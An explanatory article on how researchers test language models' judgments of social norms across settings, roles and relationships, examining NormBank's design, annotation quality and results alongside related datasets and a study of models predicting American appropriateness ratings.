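# How language models judge the same act in different settings, roles and relationships

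## What it means for a norm to depend on context

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about how to behave in a given kind of situation. Norms cover matters as small as how loudly to talk in a cinema and as grave as whether to report a brother to the police. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes norms as a group's rules for what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden "for various members in different situations". If a rule named only the act, and not who performs it or where, most people could not say whether they agreed with it.

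Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text to predict how a passage continues. People ask them what to say to a colleague, or whether to tell on a friend. To test how well models handle such questions, researchers describe an act in a situation, ask both people and a model about it, and compare the answers. The act and its situation together are called a *scenario*. A single scenario shows little about how a model handles context, because the model may give the expected answer about laughing at a party only because it rates laughing as acceptable everywhere. It is more informative to keep the act the same and change the situation.

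### One act, several verdicts

*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of about 155,000 norms tied to situations, uses drinking coffee as an example on its first page. A customer who drinks coffee in a cafe is doing what the place is for, but a barista who does so on shift is breaking a norm. The two people share a *setting*, the kind of place or occasion in which an act happens, but differ in *role*, the position a person holds in a setting.

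Their third case is a child drinking coffee in a classroom, which also breaks a norm. Here it is harder to say which change makes the act inappropriate, because the cafe has become a classroom, the customer a pupil and the adult a child. Few people would mind an adult student drinking coffee in a lecture hall, so age probably accounts for a good part of the verdict. Isolating the effect of setting requires keeping the person the same. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses American ratings that do this. Reading received an average *appropriateness rating* of 7.89 in class and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

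The coffee cases leave out *relationship*, the tie between the people involved. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) retells a story by the philosopher Peter Railton that includes it. Martha's flight is cancelled and she spends the night with Kim, a friend from college. In the morning she gets up first, makes her own breakfast and takes what she likes from Kim's refrigerator without hesitating. Suppose that she also makes coffee. If Kim had taken in a stranger from the same flight, that guest would probably have waited for Kim to offer. Both are overnight guests in the same kitchen, so the setting and role are the same and only the relationship differs. Friendship doesn't permit everything, though. Kim's diaries are on a shelf in the spare room, and Martha doesn't touch them.

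Role and relationship are easy to confuse. Leibo and colleagues, for example, classify the norm that one hugs friends but not strangers under role, though it depends on relationship. Distinguishing the two is useful because they can call for different behavior. A doctor's role ends with her shift, but her relationship to her sister holds everywhere. When her sister is also her patient, both the role and the relationship apply.

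### Two harmless details that do not combine

Ziems and colleagues note in a footnote that a waiter may drink soda, and a person may drink soda while working, but a waiter may not drink soda while working. Someone who knew only the first two judgments would wrongly predict that a waiter may drink soda on the job.

One could instead give each detail a score and add the scores. The act could start at 2 points, lose 1.5 if the person is a waiter and 1.5 if the person is working, and be acceptable if the total is zero or more. Either detail alone leaves 0.5 and both together leave −1, which matches all three verdicts. So the soda case shows that the joint verdict can't be worked out from the separate verdicts, but it doesn't rule out a sum of graded scores.

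Other norms defeat the sum as well. Leibo and colleagues describe a conversation in which one person tells a slightly critical joke about their own father and the other agrees too heartily. Many observers would hold that people may criticise their own father and not somebody else's. Call the two speakers A and B. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the points for who is speaking, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ the points for whose father the joke is about. The norm then requires

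$$s_A + f_A \ge 0, \quad s_B + f_B \ge 0, \quad s_A + f_B < 0, \quad s_B + f_A < 0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives a total of at least zero. Adding the last two gives the same total but requires it to be below zero, so no choice of numbers satisfies all four. The verdict depends on the relationship between the speaker and the father, which separate scores for each cannot represent.

Norms that depend on context are hard to write down in full. Ten yes-or-no details about a scene make 1,024 combinations for a single act, and if the verdicts for combinations do not follow from simpler ones, each may need its own entry. Ziems and colleagues consider a full list impossible. A person or a model therefore has to generalise from the cases it has met, and is most likely to fail on unusual combinations.

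### Default judgments and what overturns them

Almost everyone will say yes if asked whether it is all right to drink coffee. This is a *default judgment*, the verdict people give when they know nothing beyond the act itself. They reach it by imagining an ordinary scene, probably an adult at breakfast. The judgment is *defeasible*, meaning that people withdraw it when a new detail warrants doing so, such as the drinker being eight years old.

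In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Everyday reasoning lacks it. Most people conclude from "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, but they drop that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin, although they still believe Tweety is a bird.

Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, made this idea testable on readers. They start from a premise $P$ and a hypothesis $H$, and add an update $U$, a further sentence consistent with $P$. The update is a *weakener* if a person who learns it would probably find $H$ less likely to be true, and a *strengthener* if the person would probably find $H$ more likely. A hypothesis is defeasible if it has at least one weakener. For social norms, they dropped the premise, showed crowd workers the norm alone and asked them to continue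 it with "especially if" or "unless". For the norm that you should help your family with funeral expenses, the strengthener was that they have asked you to chip in, and the weakener was that you are not financially stable enough to help.

The definition concerns degrees. A weakener lowers confidence in the default judgment but may not overturn it. "He is a waiter" and "he is working" might each only weaken the judgment that drinking soda is fine, but together they defeat it. A later fact can also restore a defeated judgment. If the manager has asked the waiter to taste a new soda before the evening rush, he may drink it after all. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of how language models revise conclusions as facts arrive one by one, includes updates that reinstate a conclusion after an earlier update has defeated it.

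Details can also undermine a judgment in two ways, which the philosopher John Pollock distinguished and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. Suppose a new employee sees everyone in the office drinking coffee at their desks and infers that the office allows it. A sign that forbids drinks at desks is a *rebutting* defeater, because it gives the employee a reason to conclude that coffee is not allowed. If the employee instead learns that all the coffee drinkers are visitors who do not know the rules, that is an *undercutting* defeater. It removes the reason for thinking that the office permits coffee but gives no reason to think that the office forbids it, so the right answer is closer to "I don't know" than to "no".

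### Context dependence as a fact for a theory to explain

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) lists five regularities that a theory of norms has to account for. The first is that norms depend on context. The others are that their content is largely arbitrary, that people mostly follow them automatically, that they can change fast, and that sanctions hold them in place. Sanctions here include every sign of social approval or disapproval, from a prison sentence to a frown. The paper sorts context into three kinds. The first is the immediate situation, including the state people are in. The 2024 version notes, for example, that a difficult topic may not suit someone who is frightened or in pain. The second is the identity and role of those present. A role can change within an hour, while an identity such as age or caste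 changes slowly if at all. The third is the wider culture.

Leibo and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, start their explanation with a decision rule from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. A person acts as if answering three questions, about the sort of situation they face, who they are, and how someone like them would behave there. Leibo and colleagues propose that the brain answers these questions much as a language model does, by completing a pattern. What the person notices about the scene and the memories it calls up form the beginning of the pattern, and the action is its most likely continuation. In this account, behaviour varies with context because the context is part of the pattern the person is completing.

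The main rival to pattern completion is rational-choice theory, in which people compare options and pick the one with the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues grant that theories of this family can explain many of the same facts, but object that the theorist must supply the values from outside for each situation, so pattern completion explains those facts with fewer assumptions. Context dependence does little to settle that dispute. Any mechanism that takes the scene as input will give results that vary with the scene, and neither theory implies in advance that soda is a problem for the waiter and not for the programmer. Under pattern completion, that knowledge is part of what the person has absorbed from a culture, and someone still has to find out what it is.

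They define behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, and the convention must be one that people who are mostly strangers share. Norms in this sense are "not sensitive to personal relationships between individuals". "Friends may hug" still counts as a norm because it depends only on the type of relationship, so any bystander can apply it to any two friends. Whether Martha should pay for dinner because Kim paid last time depends on the history between the two of them, and the 2024 paper treats this as a separate kind of appropriateness. A scenario that says only "their best friend" gives the type of relationship but leaves out that history.

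### Four questions about the same act

Researchers ask models questions that sound alike but mean different things. The three yes-or-no wordings below come from *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), whose scenarios describe someone witnessing a crime committed by anyone from a stranger to a family member.

| Question | Wording | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How fitting is it? | A rating from 0 to 9, from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate | The standard a group shares |
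| Is it right? | "Is it right to report it in that situation?" | What the witness ought to do |
| What do people do? | "Do people report it in that situation?" | How witnesses actually behave |
| What would you do? | "Do you report it in that situation?" | The conduct of whoever is answering |

The middle two rows correspond roughly to an old distinction in social psychology between *descriptive norms*, which are what people usually do, and *injunctive norms*, which are what people think ought to be done. Cristina Bicchieri, whose account is the subject of Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, includes both in her definition of a norm. On her account, people prefer to follow a rule on condition that they have certain expectations about what others do and what others think one should do. What people do often differs from what they think ought to be done. For example, when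 asked whether it is right to report a best friend who is breaking into a house and clearing out the valuables, OpenAI's model o3-mini answered yes. When asked whether people report it, the same model answered no and cited loyalty.

The two answers don't contradict each other, because the first is a judgment and the second a prediction. Over the whole study, six models answered 1,296 prompts. Every model's median rate of "report" answers was above 0.9 when the question was what is right, but much lower and more scattered when it was what people do. The models' answers about their own conduct were closer to their answers about what is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* classes this as an inconsistency and a possible source of misalignment, which seems too strong. A witness can consistently believe that most people keep quiet and still report. It would be worrying if a model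 called reporting right, all things considered, and then declined to do it without giving a reason.

Whether the models predicted real witnesses correctly is a separate question, and the study's check on it shows how easily one can confuse what people do with what they should do. To validate the predictions, four annotators judged 80 cases, but they answered whether the witness *should* report.

What is fitting can also differ from what is right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* mentions the common division between serious "moral" matters and less serious "conventional" ones. Wearing the wrong colour to a funeral is a conventional matter, since it is unfitting but few would call it wicked. A practice can also be wrong even though people regard it as appropriate, as whole societies once regarded slavery, an example from Leibo and colleagues. Their milder example is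 the dull but necessary work in organisations, which women volunteer for, and accept when asked, more often than men. Saying yes is appropriate each time, but the resulting division of labour is unfair. The question "is it right?" is therefore ambiguous. The whistleblowing study uses it to measure the injunctive norm, meaning what a group approves of. Someone in a slaveholding society could have accurately reported that the group approved of slavery and still thought it wrong, and the question's wording doesn't specify which of these answers a model should give.

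Strimling and colleagues also gave people and models different tasks. People rated how fitting each act was, while the models estimated the average rating that Americans would give. The researchers defend the comparison by arguing that a person who rates belching in church is reporting a shared standard rather than a private taste, so each human rating is also an estimate of the group's view. This is plausible for belching. It is less plausible for kissing at the movies, where a person may give a 9 while knowing that others would not, and so be far from the average without having misjudged it.

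"What would you do?" is the hardest of the four to interpret. A person's answer states an intention, which the psychological theory behind the whistleblowing study treats as a combination of what the person thinks right, what others expect and what seems feasible. The prompts use "you" to make a model answer as an agent, but the model has no best friend and witnessed no burglary, so its reply shows how it completes a hypothetical. The prompts did not test behaviour, such as whether a model with access to somebody's email would send the report.

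## How a norm collection records setting and role

To compare a model with people across many situations, researchers need a collection of situations that people have judged. NormBank, released by Ziems and colleagues in 2023, records setting and role in separate fields, whereas earlier collections left them inside a sentence. Each entry gives a place and an act, lists conditions such as the person's job or the time of day, and labels the act under those conditions. The format has held up better than the published scores, which are now out of date. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that supplied part of the content, dates from 2020, and the models that Ziems and colleagues trained on NormBank were smaller still.

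### The five parts of a scene

Ziems and colleagues call their scheme SCENE, for Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette. It draws on the work of the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 compared social life to theatre, in which people play roles on a set before an audience that notices when they step out of character.

| Part | Examples | Main source | Number of values |
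|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Bus, elevator, amusement park | Two existing databases | 129 |
| Environment | Country, noise, weather, holiday | Research on how norms form | 404 |
| Role | Customer, server | GPT-3 | 928 |
| Attribute | Age bracket, religion, diet, "dizzy" | Research on how norms form | 578 |
| Behaviour | Drinking alcohol, going on a date | GPT-3 | 112.6 per setting |

The settings come from ConceptNet, a network of everyday words and how they relate, which supplied 80 places, and MovieGraphs, a set of annotated film clips, which supplied 255. Ziems and colleagues don't explain why only 129 remain. Overlap between the lists can't be the whole reason, because MovieGraphs alone supplied more than that.

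The researchers collected roles by giving GPT-3 the opening of a list, such as "Some roles at a casino:", and letting it continue. To collect behaviours, they asked it for things a person would do in a given place. Sometimes they changed "would" to "would never" to get unusual acts, and sometimes they gave the imagined person an attribute. GPT-3 produced an average of 776.5 behaviours per setting. Programs and then people cut that to 112.6, partly by removing words such as "properly" that would reveal the judgment.

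Feedback from people using the scheme also led Ziems and colleagues to add a group of environmental conditions for occasions that are formal, sacred or closed to some people. Annotators found the value they wanted in a menu 69% of the time. They had the most trouble recording what else the person was doing at that moment, and typed in their own value for it in 59% of cases.

SCENE has no field for relationship. An annotator can describe a second person, so an entry can contain a server and a customer, or a smoker and the child sitting next to him. But an annotator would record Martha and Kim, the college friends in Railton's story, as guest and host, and would do the same for Kim and a stranger from the same flight. An annotator who wanted to record the friendship would have to type it in.

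### One entry as a logical condition

Annotators saw a setting and a behaviour and stated when the behaviour is *expected*, when it is *okay* and when it is *unexpected*. They built each condition from a category, a name, a relation ("is" or "is not") and a value, for example "role, dentist's office role, is, patient". They joined conditions into groups with AND and joined the groups with OR, a structure called disjunctive normal form.

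Ziems and colleagues give spitting at a dentist's office as an example. If $x$ is the person who spits, one annotation reads

$$\text{unexpected} \;\Leftarrow\; \big(\text{role}(x)=\text{dentist}\big) \;\lor\; \big(\text{role}(x)=\text{patient} \,\land\, \text{behaviour}(x)=\text{checking in}\big).$$

A dentist who spits meets the condition on the left, and a patient who spits at the reception desk meets the one on the right. A patient in the chair with a mouthful of rinse meets neither, so the annotation doesn't cover that case, and an annotator can list it under "expected". Each group of conditions joined by AND counts as one *situation*, so this annotation contains two. NormBank has 155,423 norms built from 70,215 distinct situations, averaging 2.63 conditions per norm.

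Joining conditions with AND lets the format represent the norm that people may criticise their own father but not somebody else's, which no sum of separate scores for the speaker and the father can do. The norm takes one line: the speaker is A and the father is A's, or the speaker is B and the father is B's. But someone has to write out every such combination. Ziems and colleagues name this as a limit of their format, since the logic of some situations may be too hard for a person to formulate, or the list of conditions too long for a model to process.

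Workers had to answer five of six test questions correctly before they could take part, because the logic is easy to get wrong even in small cases. Two of the questions assumed that Judaism, Hinduism, veganism and vegetarianism all rule out shrimp. Joining the four with AND would be a mistake in the entry for when eating shrimp is unexpected, because the entry would then apply only to a Jewish Hindu who is both vegan and vegetarian. The entry for when eating shrimp is "okay" does need AND, between four conditions that each begin with "is not".

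### Starting from the act or from the story

In most earlier work, researchers started with a story and asked what norm it brought to mind. For *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories. Crowd workers wrote one to five "rules of thumb" for each situation, 292,000 in all, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

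A rule in this form can mention anything, but the instructions steered workers away from detail. Workers were told to explain the basics as if to a five-year-old and to write rules that would apply to other situations. Forbes and colleagues preferred a rule against selfishness to one against refusing to share your macaroni cheese with your younger brother. The broader rule covers more cases but leaves out the family relationship. For the situation "punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge. These are reasonable, but they don't settle whether this punch was justified. Forbes and colleagues also concede in a footnote that it matters who the people are, since calling the police on neighbours might be worse if the neighbours are African American, because of racial profiling. Their rule that people should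 report crimes doesn't include the neighbours' race.

Ziems and colleagues reversed the order by giving annotators the act first and asking for circumstances that would make it expected, merely okay or unexpected. Stories of daily life mostly contain ordinary combinations of act and circumstance, so an annotator who starts from a story rarely comes across unusual ones. To say when carrying a gun on an airplane is expected, an annotator must think of someone like an air marshal. The qualification test included this act, and the correct answer was that it can be expected.

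The reversal also produces entries in which the same act in the same place has opposite labels because one or two conditions differ. A model that has learned only that guns are bad and laughter is good will fail on such entries, but it could do fairly well on a collection in which each act mostly occurs in its usual setting. Rudinger and colleagues got similar contrasts, written as sentences instead of fields, by starting from a rule and asking for details that strengthen or weaken it.

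NormBank's annotators earned a bonus for every condition they added, which rewarded elaborate scenes as well as realistic ones. NormBank also doesn't record how often a situation arises, so a high score on it doesn't guarantee good judgement in everyday situations.

Ziems and colleagues use Delphi, a 2021 model trained to give short moral verdicts on acts described in a phrase, to illustrate the danger of assuming the usual setting. Delphi rated three acts inappropriate: yelling and clenching your fists, breathing heavily, and asking someone personal questions about their sex life. NormBank records the first as acceptable for guests on a roller coaster, the second for athletes on a running track and the third for doctors at a routine checkup. The verdicts on yelling and on the personal questions seem defensible as defaults, since most people would also object to questions about their sex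 life if they knew nothing else. The verdict on breathing heavily is stranger, because many people would think of exercise first. It would be a clearer failure if Delphi still rated the questions inappropriate when told that a doctor is asking them, but Ziems and colleagues do not report that comparison.

### What "expected" covers

Each of the three labels combines an injunctive norm (what ought to happen) with a descriptive one (what usually happens). A behaviour is "expected" if duty requires it or people think it very likely, "okay" if it is permitted or moderately likely, and "unexpected" if it is forbidden, stigmatised, taboo or otherwise very unlikely.

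People often do what is required of them. A shop owner keeps the shop tidy because the job requires it, and nearly all shop owners do. But drivers on an empty motorway often break the speed limit, so speeding is expected because it is common and unexpected because it is illegal. Annotators could not label one behaviour both "expected" and "okay" under the same conditions, but their test didn't address conflicts like this one.

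In two of their published examples, Ziems and colleagues apply the label "unexpected" to a barista talking about sex in a cafe and to someone growing tomatoes in a garden in freezing temperatures without a greenhouse. Customers would disapprove of the barista, but nobody would disapprove of the gardener, whose plants would die. Leibo and colleagues require a norm to be backed by a shared convention of sanctioning, so only the expectation about the barista qualifies. Other entries probably have the same problem as the tomato example, since the people Ziems and colleagues asked to check the collection found that only 72.9% of the conditions helped to express a human rule or expectation.

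Another answer in the qualification test suggests that annotators applied a stricter standard than the definition. According to this answer, reading a book is *not* expected of an airplane passenger, although plenty of passengers read. An annotator who follows it will reserve "expected" for acts whose absence would be noticeable. That reading is sensible, but it makes "expected" closer to duty than to probability.

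Forbes and colleagues had workers judge separately whether an act is good or bad, how many people would agree, how much cultural pressure there is to do it or avoid it, and whether it is legal. Workers found some morally charged acts that people feel free to do or not do, and some morally neutral acts that people feel strong pressure to do or avoid, and a single label can't properly record either kind.

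Ziems and colleagues chose the language of expectation to describe observable social life without ruling on ethics, and they ask users to sign an agreement not to treat the collection as advice. Describing acts as expected or unexpected suits a home robot that should avoid startling people, since anything very unlikely is startling whether or not it is taboo. It is less suitable for a chatbot, because when a user asks whether an act would offend the hosts, "unexpected" may mean only that few guests do it.

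### How many entries other people accept

Annotators received training, individual feedback on trial tasks and random audits, and their median pay was $30 an hour. But when Ziems and colleagues showed the finished entries to other evaluators, a majority of the evaluators accepted the label for only 55.0% of entries. In 17.5% of entries, the conditions could not all be true together.

Some of the rejected entries may be right. One annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians on Cambodian New Year, which reflects a real tradition, Pithi Srang Preah. Another, who apparently did not know the tradition, marked it as unexpected. Such disagreement is likely for unusual situations, because fewer people have the experience to judge them. Other rejected entries are presumably wrong, and the 55% figure does not show how many there are of each kind.

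In the main test, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models from 2018 and 2019 to predict the label from the setting, the behaviour and the conditions. They kept each pair of setting and behaviour in only one part of the data, so no test pair appeared in training. RoBERTa did best, with an accuracy of 75.4% and an F1 score of 72.1, compared with 71.3 for BERT and 67.1 for ALBERT. F1 combines how often a predicted label is right with how many cases of that label the model finds.

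RoBERTa's accuracy of 75.4% is higher than it should be if the labels cleanly recorded shared norms. If the entries the evaluators checked are typical of the test set, a model that always sided with the evaluators would match the annotators' labels only about 55% of the time. RoBERTa matched them 75% of the time, so in at least 20 of every 100 entries it reproduced a label that most evaluators had rejected. The estimate is rough, since an evaluator might reject an entry as incomplete while agreeing with its label, but it suggests that the model learned some of the annotators' habits along with the norms.

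One such habit may be visible in the seven entries that Ziems and colleagues print in a prompt. They contain six conditions with "is not", and five of those belong to entries labelled "okay". People naturally describe what is merely permitted by listing exceptions, as in the shrimp example, where the right answer for "okay" was a list of denials. A classifier could learn to guess "okay" whenever it saw several denials, without knowing anything about restaurants or limousines. Seven entries are too few to establish a pattern. Training a classifier on conditions with the setting and behaviour removed would have measured the effect, but Ziems and colleagues do not report doing this.

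### Models that write the conditions

The second experiment reversed the task. A model was given a setting, a behaviour and a label, and had to write conditions that make the label true. Ziems and colleagues trained BART, GPT-2 and T5 to do this and also tested two versions of GPT-3, which were given only the seven printed examples. The table gives the human ratings for the best trained model, the better GPT-3 version and the annotators' own entries.

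| Author of the conditions | Conditions per entry | Conditions can all be true | Label is correct | Conditions express a norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on NormBank | 1.62 | 100% | 46.0% | 91.9% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 2.34 | 95.0% | 61.1% | 91.8% |
| Human annotators | 2.68 | 82.5% | 55.0% | 72.9% |

Ziems and colleagues conclude that BART comes close to human quality and that NormBank can therefore support its own expansion. The first claim is plausible, although BART's perfect consistency score is partly due to brevity, since a list of one or two conditions leaves little room for contradiction. The second claim doesn't follow as easily, because if evaluators reject more than half of what BART writes, expanding the collection this way would add more wrong or disputed entries than accepted ones.

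Ziems and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 outscored the human annotators partly because it wrote more conventional situations, which are easier to get right and easier to recognise as right. For example, GPT-3 wrote that leaving the gate open is expected of a homeowner in the backyard, while BART added that the homeowner is working outside. If they are right, GPT-3 scored higher partly by avoiding the rare cases that NormBank was built to collect.

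The differences may also be partly noise. Ziems and colleagues mention 300 test items per model, but all eighteen consistency and correctness percentages for the trained models are even whole numbers. That would be very unlikely with 300 items but is what 50 items would produce. With 50 items, a score of 46% has a standard error of about seven points, so the gap between BART and the human annotators could easily be due to chance.

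### Transfer to other tests

Ziems and colleagues also checked whether training on NormBank improves accuracy on four other tests. These include Dilemmas, which asks for a choice between two options on moral grounds, and Anecdotes, which asks for a judgment on a real-life story. They trained their NormBank classifier, a RoBERTa model, further on these tests and compared its accuracy with that of a RoBERTa model that had not been trained on NormBank. For a fairer comparison, they also tried models first trained on CosmosQA, a question set about causes and effects in everyday life, or Social IQa, one about people's motives and reactions.

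| Test | No extra training | NormBank first | Social IQa first | CosmosQA first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | 64.3 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 67.4 |
| Anecdotes | 68.3 | 68.7 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| CosmosQA | 59.8 | 61.2 | 63.5 | – |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 64.2 | – | 64.1 |

Extra training on NormBank produced a gain of 6.8 points on Dilemmas, but extra training on Social IQa, which contains no norm labels, produced a gain of 6.6. Social IQa also helped more than NormBank on CosmosQA. NormBank's advantage over the model without extra training is statistically significant only on Anecdotes and Dilemmas, and on Anecdotes it is 0.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from extra training on everyday social text of any sort.

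### Whose expectations the entries record

All the annotators were English speakers living in the United States in 2022, but the menu for the environment offered 195 countries. An entry about Egypt or Japan therefore records what someone in the United States believes people in that country expect. Some annotators had relevant knowledge, as the Cambodian example suggests, but others had only a general impression, and an entry does not show which kind of annotator wrote it.

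The training material had the same weakness. The shrimp questions trained workers to treat shellfish as forbidden in Hinduism, but many Hindus in Bengal, Goa and other coastal regions eat shrimp regularly. A worker who applied this lesson would write false entries about them. About a quarter of all norms involve country, religion, age, gender or a similar trait, so mistakes of this kind could affect many entries.

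A larger, more international pool of annotators would help, but it would not produce one correct label for each country. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found that people's judgments agreed less in same-country contexts than in contexts involving a culturally close or distant country, which they took as a sign of variation within cultures. They also found that the country and the scenario shifted judgments more than the age or gender of the people involved, which had measurable but small effects. By contrast, NormBank's conditions more often concern attributes (36%, with age among the most frequent) and roles (26%) than the environment, which includes country (16%). These figures aren't strictly comparable with the study's findings, because NormBank's annotators could mention age only where they thought it made a difference. Still, a model trained on the collection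 might give too much weight to who a person is and too little to where the scene takes place.

The group behind NormBank later published *CultureBank* (2024), which stores a range of views on a cultural practice to keep disagreement in the data. For *EgoNormia* (2025), a set of video clips annotated for appropriate actions, some of the same researchers still drew annotators from only one country, employing 90 people, all based in the United States.

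### What later collections kept and dropped

Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, praise the quality of NormBank and Social Chemistry 101 but object that building collections by hand is slow and expensive. They instead had ChatGPT write 155,929 norms for six cultures, almost exactly as many as NormBank contains. Each prompt describes a conversation through ten factors, including place, formality, age and gender. Three of the factors describe the relationship between the speakers, which SCENE leaves out: their social relation (such as mentor and mentee), their social distance (from family to strangers) and the difference in power between them.

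Automation brought back the problem that Ziems and colleagues had tried to avoid. Before asking for norms, Pham and colleagues removed combinations that rarely occur in real life, such as a student and a professor chatting about trivialities in a police station. The collection therefore deliberately covers only ordinary social situations. They also found that ChatGPT often ignored some of the ten factors and wrote norms that were too general. Local evaluators rated the norms 3.83 out of 5 for correctness on average, and the British norms 3.16. NormBank used yes-or-no judgments, so these ratings can't show which collection is more accurate.

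Pham and colleagues then compared training on their norms with training on Social Chemistry 101, whose free-form sentences are close to their own format. They left out NormBank, noting how different its structure is. NormBank's fields make its entries easy for a program to search or rearrange, but language models read and write sentences, and most of the tests use sentences too.

Norms written as free sentences have stayed in use longer. *ScopeBench* (2026), which covers 49 countries, tests whether models can tell universal norms from those of a particular culture. It took some of its candidate universal norms from Social Chemistry 101, and relied on newer collections and researchers living in the countries concerned for the culture-specific ones. Its label records how widely a norm applies, which NormBank's annotators could indicate only by picking a country from a menu.

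NormBank is likewise missing from the sources of two other 2026 collections. *NormViz*, a test with images, draws on CulturalBench, NormAd and SafeWorld, which its designers chose for broad cultural coverage and extensive human validation, the two points on which NormBank is weakest. *CRISP* combines CulturalBench and NormAd with a third resource, FORK, to obtain 1,629 norms, then follows the older practice of having situations written around existing norms.

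The idea of contrast has held up better than the data. *NormViz* pairs every norm with a behaviour that departs from it, and found that the visual details of a scene could be extracted much more reliably from these pairs than from the norm alone.

*NormGym* (2026) contains 50 norms invented for simulated communities, rather than familiar norms that a model may have seen in its training text and can answer from memory. The norms govern who may enter a place, how to carry out a procedure, how to act around others and how to share resources such as seats. A model has to work out each rule by watching what community members do and which acts they punish. It therefore can't succeed by recalling what it has read about cafes and dentists' offices, but its success is also little evidence that it knows how people behave there.

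## Whether models know which acts suit which settings

NormBank sorts acts into three classes, and its annotators chose which circumstances to describe, so it is hard to tell how much a change of setting affects the judgment of an act. Psychologists measure this by collecting judgments in a grid, with a row for each act and a column for each setting. Price and Bouffard (1974), in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, asked 52 undergraduates to judge how appropriate each of 15 behaviours is in each of 15 situations, 225 pairs in all.

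The ratings varied for three reasons, and each accounted for a substantial part of the variation. Some acts were more acceptable than others overall. Some situations allowed more than others, a difference Price and Bouffard called *situational constraint*. And some acts suited particular situations better or worse than those two differences would predict. Price looked more closely at these matches in a companion paper, *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations* (1974). He used the ratings to sort acts and settings into four groups each, and found that certain groups of acts were uniquely appropriate in certain groups of settings.

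### Predicting 555 American averages

Strimling and colleagues tested language models on a larger grid of the same kind. It pairs 37 acts, from drinking water to spitting and fighting, with 15 settings, including a church, a bus, a job interview and one's own room. Some of the 555 resulting scenarios are unusual, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator. For the human ratings, the researchers recruited 555 people (coincidentally the same number) in the United States online in January 2023, balanced by gender, age, politics and education. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

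The researchers asked the models to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario, and to estimate the average rating to two decimals without comment. They also explained that each phrase described an act done during a situation, so "writing on a bus" meant writing while riding the bus, not on its side. They gave each model every scenario five times and averaged the answers.

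The researchers scored the results in two ways. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in people's average ratings that a straight-line fit to the model's estimates explains. The mean absolute error is the average gap, in points, between the model's estimates and those ratings. The researchers also calculated how far each participant's ratings lay from the averages, so that they could rank a model among the people.

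| Model | $R^2$ | Mean absolute error | Participants further from the average | The same, with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Participants could only answer in whole numbers, so the last column is the fairer comparison. Even by that comparison, only two of the 555 participants did better than GPT-4.5.

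GPT-5 has the best $R^2$ but a larger mean absolute error than GPT-4.5, which is possible because $R^2$ ignores any constant shift or stretch of the scale. A model that rated every scenario one point too high would have an $R^2$ of 1 and a mean absolute error of 1. GPT-5 was slightly better than GPT-4.5 at spacing the scenarios relative to one another, but worse at putting them in the right place on the scale.

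Some error was unavoidable because each recorded average came from only 40 people. The median standard error was 0.32, so someone who knew the true national average would still miss the recorded one by about a quarter of a point. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is more than twice as large.

The ratings were more than two years old when the researchers queried the models, so some of them could in principle have appeared in the training text. Strimling and colleagues do not discuss this. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by three points or more on several scenarios, which would be odd if it were reproducing memorized ratings.

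### An average against an opinion

The ranking favours the models because they predicted an average while people gave their own opinions. A standard error of 0.32 with 40 ratings implies that individual ratings of a typical scenario have a standard deviation of about 2 points ($0.32 \times \sqrt{40}$). If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, their usual distance from the average is about 1.6 points. A participant with ordinary opinions therefore misses the average by about twice as much as any of the four models.

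The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in a blog post, *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), that the bias runs the other way. He calls the comparison rigged in favour of humans, because what people typically say defines the right answer. This is true of people as a group, but it helps an individual participant very little, since one rating in 40 hardly moves the average and nobody had asked the participants to guess that average.

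Strimling and colleagues argue that each participant was also estimating a shared standard, and they cite research on pluralistic ignorance, which finds that people constantly try to infer what others think. But pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold one view and wrongly believe that most others hold another. If it is common, people's own opinions will often differ from their estimates of the group's opinion, so it matters which of the two a study asks for. The researchers accept that a proper comparison would give people and models the same task.

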